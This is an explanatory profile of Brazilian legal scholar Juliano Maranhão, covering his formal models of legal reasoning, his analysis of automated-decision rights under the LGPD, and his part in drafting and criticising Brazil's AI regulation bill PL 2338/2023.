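# Juliano Maranhão on Brazil's AI regulation bill and legal AI

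## Who Juliano Maranhão is and what Brazil's AI bill does

Juliano Souza de Albuquerque Maranhão is a Brazilian legal scholar at the University of São Paulo (USP) who works on the logic of legal norms and the law of artificial intelligence. In 2022 he sat on the Commission of Jurists that the president of Brazil's Senate appointed to draft an AI law. Their draft became the country's main AI bill, PL (*projeto de lei*, or bill) 2338/2023. It would give people rights when AI systems make decisions about them, ban a few uses of AI and put heavier duties on riskier ones. Maranhão later criticised the bill before the Senate, and in 2025 he took a proposal on copyright and AI training to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

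### From legal logic to AI policy

Maranhão has worked on both AI applied to law and the law of AI, starting with the first. *Inteligência artificial aplicada ao direito e o direito da inteligência artificial* (Maranhão, Florêncio and Almada, 2021) distinguishes AI applied to law, meaning software that assists with legal work, from the law of AI, meaning the rules that apply when companies and public bodies automate decisions.

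He took his doctorate at USP's law school in 2004 and was a postdoctoral researcher in Utrecht University's computer science department in 2005. He has been an associate professor in USP's department of philosophy and general theory of law since 2007. The dates come from BrCris' *Juliano Souza de Albuquerque Maranhão*, a page on a Brazilian research portal, which also lists a visiting professorship in Frankfurt from 2016 to 2019 and research visits to Miami, Leipzig and Maastricht. FAPESP's *Juliano Souza Albuquerque Maranhão*, a profile on the site of São Paulo's state research foundation, has the same account and credits it to Lattes, the national database where Brazilian academics enter their own CVs. Both pages therefore rely on information that Maranhão supplied himself.

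He also helps run a conference on deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. His formal models of legal reasoning belong to that tradition.

The society for this kind of research is the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL), a nonprofit with members around the world. Its *About us* page lists subjects from formal models of legal reasoning to the automatic classification of legal texts, and it holds a conference, ICAIL, every two years. Maranhão's connection with IAAIL goes back to 2001, when he won its Donald Berman Award for the best student paper.

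Sources seem to differ on his later position there. In October 2023 he told a Senate hearing that he was one of the association's directors (Senado Federal, *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). IAAIL's *Past Executive Committees* lists him on the committees for 2020–2021 and 2021–2022 but not on the one for 2023–2025. They may both be right, because the committee that members elected in June 2021 took office only at the start of 2022. If the next handover followed the same calendar, he still had a seat when he spoke. The slides for his talk at a Senate seminar a year later, Maranhão (2024), in *Estado, Direito e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, give the same title, which is harder to reconcile with the list.

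Maranhão chaired ICAIL in June 2021, which USP in São Paulo hosted online because of the pandemic. IAAIL's *ICAIL 2021* (2021) reports about 1,380 registrations from 65 countries, a conference record, and 17 full papers out of 89 submissions. Maranhão edited the proceedings with the programme chair, Adam Wyner, according to dblp's *18th ICAIL 2021*. The programme was mostly about AI applied to law, such as summarising court documents, but Interactive AI Magazine reported that the field was paying increasing attention to the legal and ethical problems of intelligent systems. One of the 11 workshops dealt with copyright in the inputs and outputs of AI, four years before Maranhão put that question to the Chamber.

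He is also an associate researcher at USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), which he calls the "USP-IBM" centre in his 2024 slides.

### Lawgorithm, Legal Grounds and the law firm

Maranhão is president of Lawgorithm, an AI research association through which he does much of his work outside the university. The ICAIL 2021 website was on Lawgorithm's domain. Juliana Abrusio Florêncio, who wrote the 2021 article with him, lists the association as one of her affiliations. Lawgorithm also holds the Brazilian Forum on Responsible AI, a series of meetings that is more important than these other connections for readers of his policy advice.

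In 2023 Maranhão told the Senate that a different organisation, the Legal Grounds Institute, which he also directed, promoted the forum. He said it brought together public bodies and companies from every sector of Brazilian industry, all of them heavy users of AI. He gave the forum as one of his two reasons for speaking that day about foundation models (large general models that others adapt to particular uses) and investment in them. So the concerns of organisations that use AI influenced his testimony fairly directly, and he was open about it.

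By March 2025, Lawgorithm was organising the forum. Its report on the nineteenth meeting, *XIX Fórum Brasileiro de IA Responsável* (2025), describes the participants as people who work in organisations that the regulation would directly affect. The guest speaker, Guilherme Pinheiro, was a legislative consultant at the Chamber of Deputies, which had just received the bill. Participants from the hospital sector asked which medical uses would count as high-risk and who would pay when a system caused harm. Others asked how the bill would affect research and development in private companies.

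In *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, for a hearing at the Chamber in September 2025, Maranhão listed his posts as professor at USP, director of Lawgorithm and director of the Legal Wings Institute. He no longer listed Legal Grounds.

He also practises law. The Latin American Lawyer's *Maranhão & Menezes starts its activities with a focus on AI* reports that he is one of three partners in a firm that specialises in digital law, especially AI, and also advises clients on competition and data protection. The partners came from Opice Blum, which was one of the sponsors of ICAIL 2021. One of them, Bernardo Fico, has also been executive director of Lawgorithm.

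A demanding AI law would impose costs on the companies in the forum but bring work to lawyers who advise on AI, so these ties could influence Maranhão in different directions. They do mean that he hears regularly from the organisations that would have to comply. None of his listed posts gives him a comparable connection to the people about whom AI systems make decisions, whom the bill is meant to protect.

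### What PL 2338/2023 does

Brazil's AI bill began as a draft by the Commission of Jurists, which was set up in 2022. According to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final*, the Commission's task was to prepare a single text to replace three earlier bills. One of these was PL 21/2020, a shorter bill of general principles that the Chamber had already passed. In 2023 Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed the Commission's draft as PL 2338/2023. The Senate approved a rewritten version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The bill was still in the Chamber in July 2026, when the IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, discussed its copyright section in *Indicação 76/2026* (2026).

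The bill takes a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause greater harm. To illustrate this, Laura Schertel Mendes, the Commission's rapporteur, told senators in October 2023 that a spam filter is far less risky than a facial recognition system that can put someone in prison. She cited a survey by Pablo Nunes in which 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition were black. Bruno Bioni, another member of the Commission, added at the same hearing that the risk lies in how AI is used, not in the technique. Much the same model might run a simple chatbot on a website or sift job applications, where it can keep a person out of work.

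*Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023), the bill as filed, puts duties on two groups. "Suppliers" develop AI systems, or have others develop them, to sell them or use them in a service. "Operators" use AI systems for anything beyond private, non-professional purposes. In the English-language debate, the usual terms are "developers" and "deployers."

Before a system goes on the market, its developer must assess it and grade its risk. For a spam filter, the developer then only has to keep a record of the assessment, in case the supervising authority later disagrees with the grade, and follow some basic rules on internal governance and openness. If the authority moves the system into the high-risk class, the developer must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents how the system may affect people's rights and what will reduce those effects. Thiago Sombra, also a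 member of the Commission, described this to the senators as co-regulation, since the company judges the risk of its own product.

Facial recognition faces the heavier duties from the start because biometric identification is on the bill's list of 14 high-risk purposes. Mendes summed these duties up as documentation, testing for accuracy and robustness, data management, and measures that make the system's results explainable. To run such a system continuously in public places, the police also need a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation tied to an individual case. Even then, they may use it only for crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, for crimes in progress, or to find victims and missing people. An officer must review the match before anyone acts on it.

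The rest of the high-risk list, which the authority can add to after public consultation, covers AI used in school and university admissions, hiring and firing, credit scoring, access to essential services, medical diagnosis and border control. It also includes systems that help judges establish facts and apply the law, which is Maranhão's field of research. In his lecture slides, *3º Ciclo de Debates INOVAESCOLA*, Maranhão divides legal AI into expert systems, which reason from explicit rules and can show how they reached an answer, and data systems, which find patterns in large bodies of text. The bill's definition of AI covers both, so a court that used a transparent, rule-based program to help apply a statute would be running a high-risk system, just like a court that used a neural network.

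The bill bans a few uses of AI outright. Nobody may deploy a system that uses subliminal techniques to push people into behaviour that endangers their health or safety, or that exploits the weaknesses of a group, such as children or disabled people, to the same end. Public authorities may not give citizens a general score for their social behaviour or personality and use it, in an illegitimate or disproportionate way, to decide who gets goods, services or benefits.

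The bill combines risk classes with a list of rights, and Mendes presented the combination as deliberate. Anyone affected by an AI system has the right to know beforehand that they are dealing with one and to ask for an explanation of its decision. The company must provide the explanation free of charge, in plain language and within 15 days, a deadline it can extend once. If a decision has legal effects or seriously affects a person's interests, that person can contest it and request human review. If human review is provably impossible, the operator must find another effective way to reconsider the case. A human must make the final decision when the consequences are hard to reverse or a life may be at stake. The bill also forbids discrimination by AI systems, including discrimination that results from seemingly neutral criteria. Some of these provisions build on the LGPD, Brazil's 2018 general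 data protection law, which already gives people the right to have incorrect data about them corrected.

The version the Senate passed keeps the basic design. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported on the day of the vote that the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk and sets separate rules for each level.

The Commission proposed what Mendes called a hybrid system of supervision, in which a central authority coordinates so that the law is interpreted consistently, and existing regulators apply it in their own sectors. The 2023 text didn't name the central authority. The Senate's later version gives the coordinating role to the ANPD, the data protection authority, within a new national system for AI regulation and governance (SIA). The membership of that system was in dispute almost to the end. An opinion by the bill's rapporteur in the Senate describes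 a November 2024 amendment that would have given three seats to business confederations, and the Senate's AI committee rejected it a week later.

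## Legal logic and automated decisions: his research up to 2023

Much of Maranhão's work on legal logic is about the problem judges face when a rule gives a result they can't accept. Applying the rule may cause an injustice the legislature never intended, but if judges set it aside whenever they dislike the result, it no longer constrains them and nobody can rely on it. Maranhão has tried to describe formally how a judge can make an exception while the rule keeps its authority in other cases.

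### What logic can do for a judge

Maranhão (2009), in *La lógica en el Derecho*, discussed a dispute between the philosopher Susan Haack and the Argentine legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin over what logic can do in law. Haack had argued that formal logic misses what matters most in law. Judges keep adapting the law to social change by reinterpreting it in the light of moral and political ideals, and she saw no logical tool that could explain why one interpretation is better than another. Bulygin replied that logic isn't meant to choose between interpretations, but that once people have fixed the meaning of a set of rules, it can show what follows from them, where they contradict each other and which cases they leave without an answer.

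Maranhão thought that Bulygin and Haack disagreed about law more than about logic. Bulygin saw law as a system of rules for scholars to describe, while Haack saw it as a practice of interpretation. Maranhão expected more from logic than either of them. He argued that if interpreters have reasons for preferring one reading to another, their reasoning has a pattern that logic can represent, and that only arbitrary choices cannot be represented this way.

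This is a fair reply to the claim that logic can't represent interpretation at all, but it gives Haack only part of what she wanted. A formal model can record that a judge ranked one value above another and check the ranking against the judge's other decisions, but it can't show that the ranking is right. Maranhão accepted this limit and called the article a programme of work whose promises he might not be able to keep.

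The programme aimed to combine two traditions that had been at odds. Legal positivists had used deontic logic to describe systems of rules, and later added theories of how a system changes when a legislature enacts or repeals a law. From the 1990s, researchers in AI and law preferred logics of argumentation, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger argument defeats it. Maranhão hoped that the two together could describe what 19th-century German jurists had called "legal logic", the methods lawyers use to get from a text to a rule, such as assuming that the legislature is rational and doesn't contradict itself.

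His main example is a sale, which he adapted from a 1971 book by Bulygin and Carlos Alchourrón. Carlos sells Pablo a property that belongs to Eugenio, and Eugenio wants it back. Under the rule in force, a buyer may keep the property if and only if he paid for it and acted in good faith, as Pablo did. But Eugenio is poor and needs the property to make a living, while Pablo is rich and doesn't plan to use it. Suppose the judge takes the constitutional principle that property has a social function to mean that a buyer must return property to a poor owner who lives off it. If this second rule has priority, Eugenio gets the property back.

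An argumentation logic can show why Eugenio wins. Maranhão also wants to know which rule the judge has applied. Judges who give reasons must be willing to decide the same way whenever the relevant facts are the same, so the decision commits this judge to a more detailed rule: a good-faith buyer who paid may keep the property unless the owner is poor and depends on it. Maranhão calls this step refinement.

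He defines it with the AGM theory of belief revision, which takes its name from Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. One of its operations, contraction (÷), removes a statement from a system while changing as little else as possible. If A is the system of rules, b is the original rule and h(b) is the condition that defeats it, refinement is:

A # b = A ÷ (h(b) → b)

In the example, the judge gives up only the claim that the buyer may keep the property when the owner is poor. The system still contains the rule for owners who aren't poor. A stronger version, global refinement, also adds the opposite result when the owner is poor, so the buyer must return the property.

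Refinement answers an objection by the legal theorist Aleksander Peczenik, who argued that theories of revision fit only the repeal of rules. A judge who sets a rule aside in one case doesn't repeal it, he said, since it may well decide the next one. With refinement, the rule survives for the next case. Henry Prakken, an AI and law researcher, objected that revision compares whole sets of rules and so can't follow an argument step by step. Maranhão replies that argumentation logic deals with how one side wins, and refinement with the general rule that results.

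Judges can also refine definitions. Pablo may not have known who owned the property, even though he could easily have found out. A judge might start from the rule that ignorance counts as good faith, then refine it so that careless ignorance counts as bad faith. A stricter definition of good faith gives owners more weight and makes contracts less secure.

Maranhão rejects the view that judges should never qualify a rule, because its moral or political purpose would then have no bearing on how they apply it. He also rejects reconsidering every purpose in every case, because judges could then reach the same decisions without the rule. He leaves it to the interpreter to choose a point between these extremes. His 2009 article therefore explains how a rule can still hold after a judge makes an exception, but not how bad a result must be to justify one.

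To go further, he needed to connect rules with values. He started from a model by Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor, in which an interpreter builds a theory to explain past decisions. For example, a good-faith buyer might have kept a property in one precedent, and a poor owner might have got one back in another. A theory that links the first decision to the security of contracts and the second to the social function of property explains both without ranking the two values. If a poor owner then wins a third case against a good-faith buyer, the theory has to rank social function above the security of contracts. The theory with this ranking is better because it explains more decisions.

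Maranhão criticized models of this kind for taking the values as given, when part of a lawyer's skill is to find values that nobody has yet named. He suggested inferring the values from the rules, as the hypothesis that best explains them.

### Input/output logic and changes in the law

His later papers use input/output logic, which treats a norm as a pair of a condition and a consequence. The input is a set of facts, and the output is the consequences of the norms whose conditions those facts satisfy. In the property case, the pair would be (paid and in good faith, may keep the property).

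The format avoids a problem with ordinary "if... then" statements. From "if it rains, the street gets wet," classical logic lets us infer that if the street isn't wet, it hasn't rained. The same inference looks wrong for norms. If Pablo must return the property, it doesn't follow that he acted in bad faith, since he may have lost for another reason. Prakken had raised this kind of objection to classical deontic logic, and basic input/output logics don't allow the inference.

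Sets of norms can also form a chain, in which the output of one is the input to the next. Maranhão's 2017 ICAIL paper, *A logical architecture for dynamic legal interpretation*, connects them in this way. *Value assessment and revision in legal interpretation* (Maranhão and Sartor, 2019) describes the parts of this architecture as conceptual, deontological and axiological rules, which are roughly definitions, enacted norms and norms based on values.

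Chains of norms make the law harder to change, because an unwanted result may depend on more than one norm. Maranhão and E. G. de Souza studied this problem in *Contraction of Combined Normative Sets*, a paper for the deontic logic conference DEON 2018. For example, one norm might class careless ignorance as good faith, while another lets good-faith buyers keep what they bought. A judge who thinks a careless buyer should lose could change either norm. Redefining good faith would affect every other rule that uses the term, while adding an exception to the property rule would not. The judge can use logic to identify both options, but needs some other reason to choose between them.

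In *Normative Change*, a later overview, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2023) treat the content of legal rules, their validity and their ability to produce effects as closely linked questions, but say that different formal models seem better suited to each. This is more cautious than the hope in the 2009 article for one combined model of interpretation.

### Weighing values: the phone search in *Riley v. California*

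The 2019 paper added a way of balancing values to the earlier architecture. Maranhão and Sartor (2021), in *Interpretive normative systems*, a paper for the DEON 2020/2021 conference, used this to define a legal system in a way that people with different views on law and morality could accept. Their model has four kinds of rules:

- Conceptual rules classify facts. For example, a phone counts as property that holds personal data.
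- Modulation rules state how much a fact strengthens or weakens an action's effect on a value. For instance, an arrest makes a search more important for safety.
- Deontological rules are enacted norms that forbid, require or permit an action under stated conditions.
- Axiological rules forbid or permit an action because of its effect on a value, such as privacy or safety.

To work out an action's effect on a value, the interpreter starts with a baseline, adds a number for each relevant fact (or "factor") and multiplies the sum by the weight of the value:

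effect = weight × (baseline + factors present)

Their example is *Riley v. California*, a 2014 case in which the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. Officers already needed no warrant to search other things the person was carrying, so the Court had to decide whether a phone is different.

Safety has a weight of 0.6. A search has a baseline effect of 0.2 on safety, and an arrest adds 0.8, so the total in favour of the search is 0.6 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.60.

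Privacy and property are on the other side, each with a weight of 0.4. For an ordinary item that holds personal data, such as a diary, the privacy effect is 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.32 and the property effect is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Their sum is 0.48, which is less than 0.60, so the police may search the item.

A phone holds far more information about its owner's life, so the model adds a further factor of 1. Privacy rises to 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.6 + 1) = 0.72 and the total against the search rises to 0.88, which makes the search wrong by a margin of 0.28. If there was no arrest, the safety effect falls to 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the margin grows to 0.76.

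| Situation | For the search | Against the search | Result on values alone |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Arrest, ordinary item with personal data | 0.60 | 0.48 | Permitted by 0.12 |
| Arrest, phone | 0.60 | 0.88 | Forbidden by 0.28 |
| No arrest, phone | 0.12 | 0.88 | Forbidden by 0.76 |

These are moral results, and the law may differ. Suppose a legislature enacts a rule that lets police search anyone's phone, with or without an arrest. A strict positivist would say both phone searches are lawful, because the legislature has permitted them. On a strong natural law view, neither is lawful, because both are wrong on balance.

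After the Second World War, the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch proposed a position in between. Under his formula, an unjust enacted rule remains law unless its injustice becomes intolerable. Maranhão and Sartor represent "intolerable" as a numerical threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the enacted permission still holds after an arrest, because the margin is 0.28 and the permission is therefore wrong but tolerable. Without an arrest, the margin is 0.76, which exceeds the threshold, so the permission fails. The permission would fail in both cases at a threshold of 0.2 and hold in both at 0.8.

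This partly fills the gap in the 2009 article. Maranhão and Sartor distinguish eight theories of law with the help of a threshold of injustice. A rule keeps its authority despite small injustices but loses it when the injustice is extreme, and the threshold marks the boundary. For one of the theories, "relative natural law," the result seems to depend on where the threshold lies. If so, the answer in their comparison table holds only for the threshold they chose, not for the theory in general.

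The interpreter chooses all the numbers, and some results are more sensitive to those choices than others. The search of the diary would become unlawful if an arrest added less than 0.6 to safety, rather than the 0.8 used here. The phone result is less sensitive, since the extra phone factor could fall from 1 to just above 0.3 without changing the balance. That result would also hold without any property interest, because privacy alone, at 0.72, outweighs safety. But leaving out property would reduce the margin without an arrest to exactly 0.6, and whether the enacted permission still held would then depend on whether a margin has to reach the threshold or exceed it.

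So the arithmetic can't settle a real dispute about how much privacy matters. It's more useful for making judges state their assumptions, which others can then test against the next case.

A more serious limitation is that the model evaluates one action at a time. In *Riley*, the police had the obvious alternative of taking the phone, keeping it from being wiped and asking a judge for a warrant. That would protect most of the safety interest with much less harm to privacy. Courts that apply a proportionality test usually ask whether a less harmful measure would do, and a model that scores only the search can't be used to answer that question. The 2021 paper also uses a fixed set of rules and leaves their revision to later work, although revision was central to Maranhão's earlier papers.

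### Automated decisions in courts and companies

In these models, every conclusion can be traced to a rule or a value that someone can challenge. Systems that learn from data don't work this way, and this difference is the main link between Maranhão's work on logic and his writing on automated decisions.

In their 2021 article on AI and law, Maranhão and colleagues accept that machine learning has been extremely useful to lawyers and courts, especially for prediction. They object that it works through correlations, while a legal decision needs a justification based on norms. For example, a program trained on property disputes might learn that poor owners often win without showing that poverty is a legally valid reason for the result. They therefore expect the next generation of legal AI to combine machine learning with explicit models of legal knowledge. Because the article is a literature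 review, they support this expectation with argument rather than tests of such hybrid systems.

Brazilian courts were already making growing use of automation. Maranhão and colleagues point to Resolution 332/2020 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), the body that oversees court administration, which sets ethical, transparency and governance requirements for AI in judicial settings. They also warn that fear of misuse can lead institutions to use AI too little and lose its benefits.

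Outside the courts, the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, was the main source of protection. Almada and Maranhão (2023) analyse its Article 20 in detail in *Contribuições e limites da Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados*. People can request a review and an explanation of any decision that affects their interests and was made solely by automated processing of their personal data. If an organisation refuses to give an explanation on grounds of trade secrecy, the ANPD, the data protection authority, may audit the system for discrimination.

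Review gives people more than the right to correct their data. If a program rejects a job applicant, the rejection can be unfair or unlawful even when all the data about the applicant is accurate. According to Almada and Maranhão, a review should therefore cover the whole process that led to the decision, though the reviewer may still come to the same conclusion.

They find that Brazilian law is more permissive than EU law but covers a broader range of decisions. European courts and regulators tend to read the EU's data protection regulation as a ban on fully automated decisions, with exceptions, while the LGPD implicitly allows such decisions and offers remedies afterwards. The Brazilian right applies to decisions that affect any legally protected interest, whereas EU law covers only those with legal or similarly significant effects.

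The LGPD doesn't require a human to carry out the review. The law Congress first passed did, but a provisional measure removed the requirement in 2018. Congress put it back, and the president vetoed it in 2019 on the grounds that it could make many business models unviable, including those of financial institutions. An attempt to override the veto fell short of the required absolute majority.

Almada and Maranhão nevertheless argue that the ANPD could require human review in particular cases. Article 46 of the LGPD allows the ANPD to set minimum technical standards for protecting personal data. If software can't properly review a certain kind of decision, they reason, the right to review is meaningless without a human reviewer, so the ANPD may require one. The requirement would lapse once adequate technology existed.

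The paragraph that the president vetoed had left the details of human review to the ANPD, so a company could reasonably object that the veto took away this power. Almada and Maranhão reply that lawmakers rejected a general rule, which doesn't rule out narrower ones. Their reply is plausible if the ANPD's rules cover only a few kinds of decisions, but it gets weaker with each kind the ANPD adds.

Their technical argument is also dated. In 2023 they thought that automated review was workable only for particularly simple tasks, partly because computers had trouble with ambiguous legal texts and with humour. Language models have since become much better at both. They also asked how anyone would know whether the reviewing system was making a fair assessment or just approving what the first system had done, a concern that doesn't depend on how capable the software is.

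Opacity also makes decisions hard to explain. A credit decision may depend on hundreds of variables, and even an expert may be unable to say which one led to a refusal. Almada and Maranhão recommend explainable AI, a group of techniques for making a system's results understandable, though they mention research that found limits to such explanations. They also argue that organisations must plan for review when they design a system, because Article 46 requires protective measures from the design stage onwards. Such review can conflict with privacy, because an organisation may need to collect more personal data to find out whether a system discriminates, while good privacy practice is to collect as little as possible.

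The biggest gap they identify comes from the word "solely." If an employee makes the final decision based on a program's recommendation, the right to review doesn't apply. They narrow the gap a little by reading Article 20 as covering the creation of a profile as well as its use. A bank customer could then challenge an automated credit score even if a human decided on the loan. The right also belongs to individuals, so it works poorly against discrimination that shows up only across a whole group.

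Almada and Maranhão concluded that data protection law was necessary but not sufficient for regulating AI. They said their proposals could not replace AI-specific rules like those being debated in PL 21/2020 and the Commission of Jurists' draft, which Maranhão had helped write.

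## Drafting the Senate bill and criticising it, 2022 to 2024

PL 21/2020, the AI bill that the Chamber of Deputies passed in 2021, consisted mostly of general principles. Maranhão criticised it by proposing amendments. With Vainzof and other colleagues, he drafted new chapters on innovation, governance and certification in *Proposta para aperfeiçoamento do Substitutivo ao PL 21/20* (Maranhão, Vainzof et al., 2023). The legal news site ConJur appears to have posted the proposal in September 2023, but the newest law it cites is from June 2021, so he and his colleagues may have written it before he joined the Commission of Jurists.

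The governance chapter would have added duties that a regulator could enforce. Anyone selling or using a high-risk system would first have had to set up and document a way of managing its risks, including an impact analysis covering likely misuse as well as normal use, controls against discriminatory bias, automatic logs, and tests of accuracy and security. A statute or a regulator would have decided which systems were high-risk, and would have had to justify the decision by the danger to civil liberties and fundamental rights. Maranhão was therefore proposing mandatory, risk-based rules of the kind he later criticised in PL 2338/2023.

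Companies could also write codes of conduct or get certified by an outside body, and use either as evidence that they had complied with the law. AI companies could form a self-regulation body too. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation would recognise this body only if it accepted complaints about abusive uses of AI and let independent analysts decide them. The analysts would come from consumer groups, the press, universities and other parts of society.

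Data Privacy Brasil, which Bruno Bioni founded, was sceptical of approaches that rely on ethics and voluntary guidelines. Its *Nota Técnica* (2021) links the weakness of these approaches to the assumption that harm is individual and that people can avoid it through their own choices in a free market. If a hiring program ranks women slightly lower, for example, no single applicant can detect this or pick a fairer program. Maranhão's amendments would have dealt with such a program only if a law or a regulator had classed it as high-risk.

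### How the Commission of Jurists worked

Rodrigo Pacheco, the president of the Senate, created the Commission on 17 February 2022 and gave it 120 days, which the Senate later doubled. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge on the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Maranhão was one of 18 members.

The Commission held 12 public panels in April and May 2022 and an international seminar in June, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). It also received 102 written submissions. Five subgroups then drafted the chapters, covering concepts and principles, rights and governance, risk classes and impact assessment, innovation, and supervision. Maranhão didn't lead any of the subgroups.

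It's hard to tell from the public record who argued for what. Claudia Lima Marques, another member, said that the members had spoken little in the public meetings and done most of their work in others. Mendes said that the final text was unanimous, so Maranhão accepted the draft as a whole, though he may not have agreed with every article.

At the commission's first meeting, Maranhão said that the impulse to regulate a technology normally comes from worry about its risks. He asked his colleagues to also consider incentives for investment and ways to cut bureaucracy (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022).

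India Education Diary's *Facial recognition is a controversial topic in a bill to regulate AI*, an undated English version of a USP article, includes Maranhão's explanation of the draft. He said the members had studied foreign proposals, mainly the European one, which he considered the most robust. They had left detailed best practices out of the law, he said, because the technology would soon make them obsolete. Organisations would have a duty to follow good practice, and each sector could work out the details in its own code of conduct.

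### The draft and the European model

The members approved the draft on 1 December 2022. When she presented it, as recorded in Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Mendes said they had paid close attention to Brazil's inequality and structural racism. Developers and operators of high-risk systems would have to manage their data in ways that reduce discriminatory bias, and an inclusive team would have to design the system. Public bodies would also have to consult the public before using a high-risk system and publish their impact assessments.

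Maranhão said that facial recognition was one of the topics the members discussed most. He said that real-time recognition in public places would record the movements of people not suspected of anything, and that the technology was less accurate for black people and for women. About 80% of the errors in early Brazilian trials had affected black people, he said. He called its real-time use in public an "intolerable" risk, but the draft restricted police use instead of banning it.

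The rules on civil liability also depended on risk. If a high-risk system caused damage, the developer and the operator would have to pay for their share of the damage even if neither had been careless. For other systems, the law would presume they were at fault unless they proved otherwise. The draft treated autonomous vehicles as high-risk only where they could endanger people, so a company that ran self-driving cars on public streets would fall under the first rule, while a farmer whose self-driving planter damaged a neighbour's fence would probably fall under the second.

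Industry had asked for something similar in April 2022, when Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers, called for liability that varied with risk, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). He cited a 2020 resolution of the European Parliament that applied fault-based liability to low-risk systems. The Commission adopted liability tiers of this kind and left the Consumer Defence Code in place. Under that code, a customer doesn't have to prove fault and can claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, whatever the system's risk class.

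Mendes argued that a central authority was needed to receive the impact assessments, update the list of high-risk uses and check that companies complied. The draft left the choice of authority to the executive branch.

Assessments may also be harder to carry out than the draft suggests. At a July 2024 hearing, recorded in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the computer scientist Wagner Meira Júnior said a company would have to keep repeating them because the systems and their users change all the time. He also warned that understanding a system well enough to explain it could expose personal data or trade secrets.

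Maranhão's amendments to PL 21/2020 show that he supported mandatory impact analysis for high-risk systems. He didn't discuss liability in his remarks at the Commission's vote or in his recorded testimony in 2023 and 2024, so the liability rules are best read as the Commission's collective work.

The Commission's draft shows European influence. At the first meeting, Cueva had pointed out that the EU's draft singled out subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and the Commission's draft banned both. But it went further than the EU in two ways. It gave rights, including the right to an explanation, to everyone affected by an AI system at any level of risk, whereas the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act covers only certain high-risk systems. It also included rules on civil liability, which the EU left out of its act.

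### Where Brazil fits in the AI market

At the vote in December 2022, Maranhão described the lack of investment rules as a choice about scope. According to Senado Federal, he said the members had concentrated on the relations between developers, operators, users and the people affected, in line with international practice, and that investment, jobs and the environment would be debated later.

He reopened the question on 17 October 2023, before the Senate AI committee (CTIA). ChatGPT had come out the day before the Commission's vote, and he argued that foundation models had since changed the market. Companies used to develop specialised systems independently. Now they formed a supply chain with three stages:

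- **Infrastructure:** computing power, expert teams and data for training.
- **Foundation models:** models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and versions that companies adapt to a field such as law.
- **Applications:** products and in-house tools that use those models.

Developing a large foundation model cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Maranhão asked whether Brazil wanted only to apply other countries' models or also to build its own. He thought Brazil could lead in Portuguese-language models and become important for Spanish and other Latin languages.

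Supporters of PL 21/2020 said that the detailed duties in PL 2338/2023 would hold back investment. Supporters of PL 2338/2023 replied that PL 21/2020 (misprinted as "2.120" in the Senate transcript) was too vague to give investors legal certainty. Maranhão said that neither bill removed the institutional barriers to investment in Brazil, and suggested several ways to remove them.

His first proposal was more flexible public procurement. Public bodies were building AI systems themselves, he said, because the contracting rules made it hard to order a solution to a specific problem. He also wanted the national fund for science and technology to pay for large projects in computing capacity, databases and training for specialists. A second fund, which serves collective interests such as consumer protection, could pay for AI that benefits consumers.

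He asked for rules to make it easier for companies to invest in universities, and cited German industry as an example of what such cooperation can achieve. He also wanted support for small and medium-sized companies and wider use of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. His amendments to PL 21/2020 had contained several of these ideas, including the use of both funds.

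He was more critical in his next testimony, on 2 July 2024. He said he had pressed the Commission hard for a chapter on investment and that it had refused. In 2023 he had said only that the members discussed such rules and left them out. The two accounts are compatible, and his remarks at the first meeting show the subject mattered to him from the start.

But he exaggerated when he said the original bill contained no rules to promote AI. Article 38, which he himself had cited in 2023, allowed sandboxes, and the bill also included a right to use data for text and data mining. He was right that it had no programme of public investment.

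The Senate committee had since added one, at least on paper. By Maranhão's count, an early version of its text contained 11 measures to encourage innovation, but the June 2024 version had only three, mainly sandboxes and support for smaller companies. The new version had also dropped the use of the collective-interest fund for AI. He wasn't fully satisfied with the earlier 11 measures either, because they were only guidelines. He wanted binding rules, or at least a deadline for the executive branch to issue them.

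His count may not apply to the bill the Senate passed that December. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, presented another version on 28 November, as Brasil de Fato reported shortly before the committee's vote. The bill still faced resistance from the National Confederation of Industry, Google and Meta.

In July Maranhão also added energy to his account of the supply chain. He argued that Brazil could supply clean power for AI and should press for international rules that require AI to run on it. He suggested that data from the courts and the public health system could support Brazilian foundation models. Such data may be a better basis for a national model than language alone, because the leading foreign models already work well in Portuguese. But health records are sensitive personal data, and he didn't explain in his recorded testimony how developers could use them lawfully.

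Money is another problem. Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of technology companies, told the same hearing that Google's Gemini Ultra had cost almost $200 million to train. He put investment in generative AI in 2023 at $25 billion, or about 138 billion reais, while the science ministry's innovation budget for 2024 was no more than 13 billion reais. Better use of public funds couldn't close that gap, but it could pay for adapting existing models to Brazilian law or medicine, which Maranhão had included in the second stage of his supply chain.

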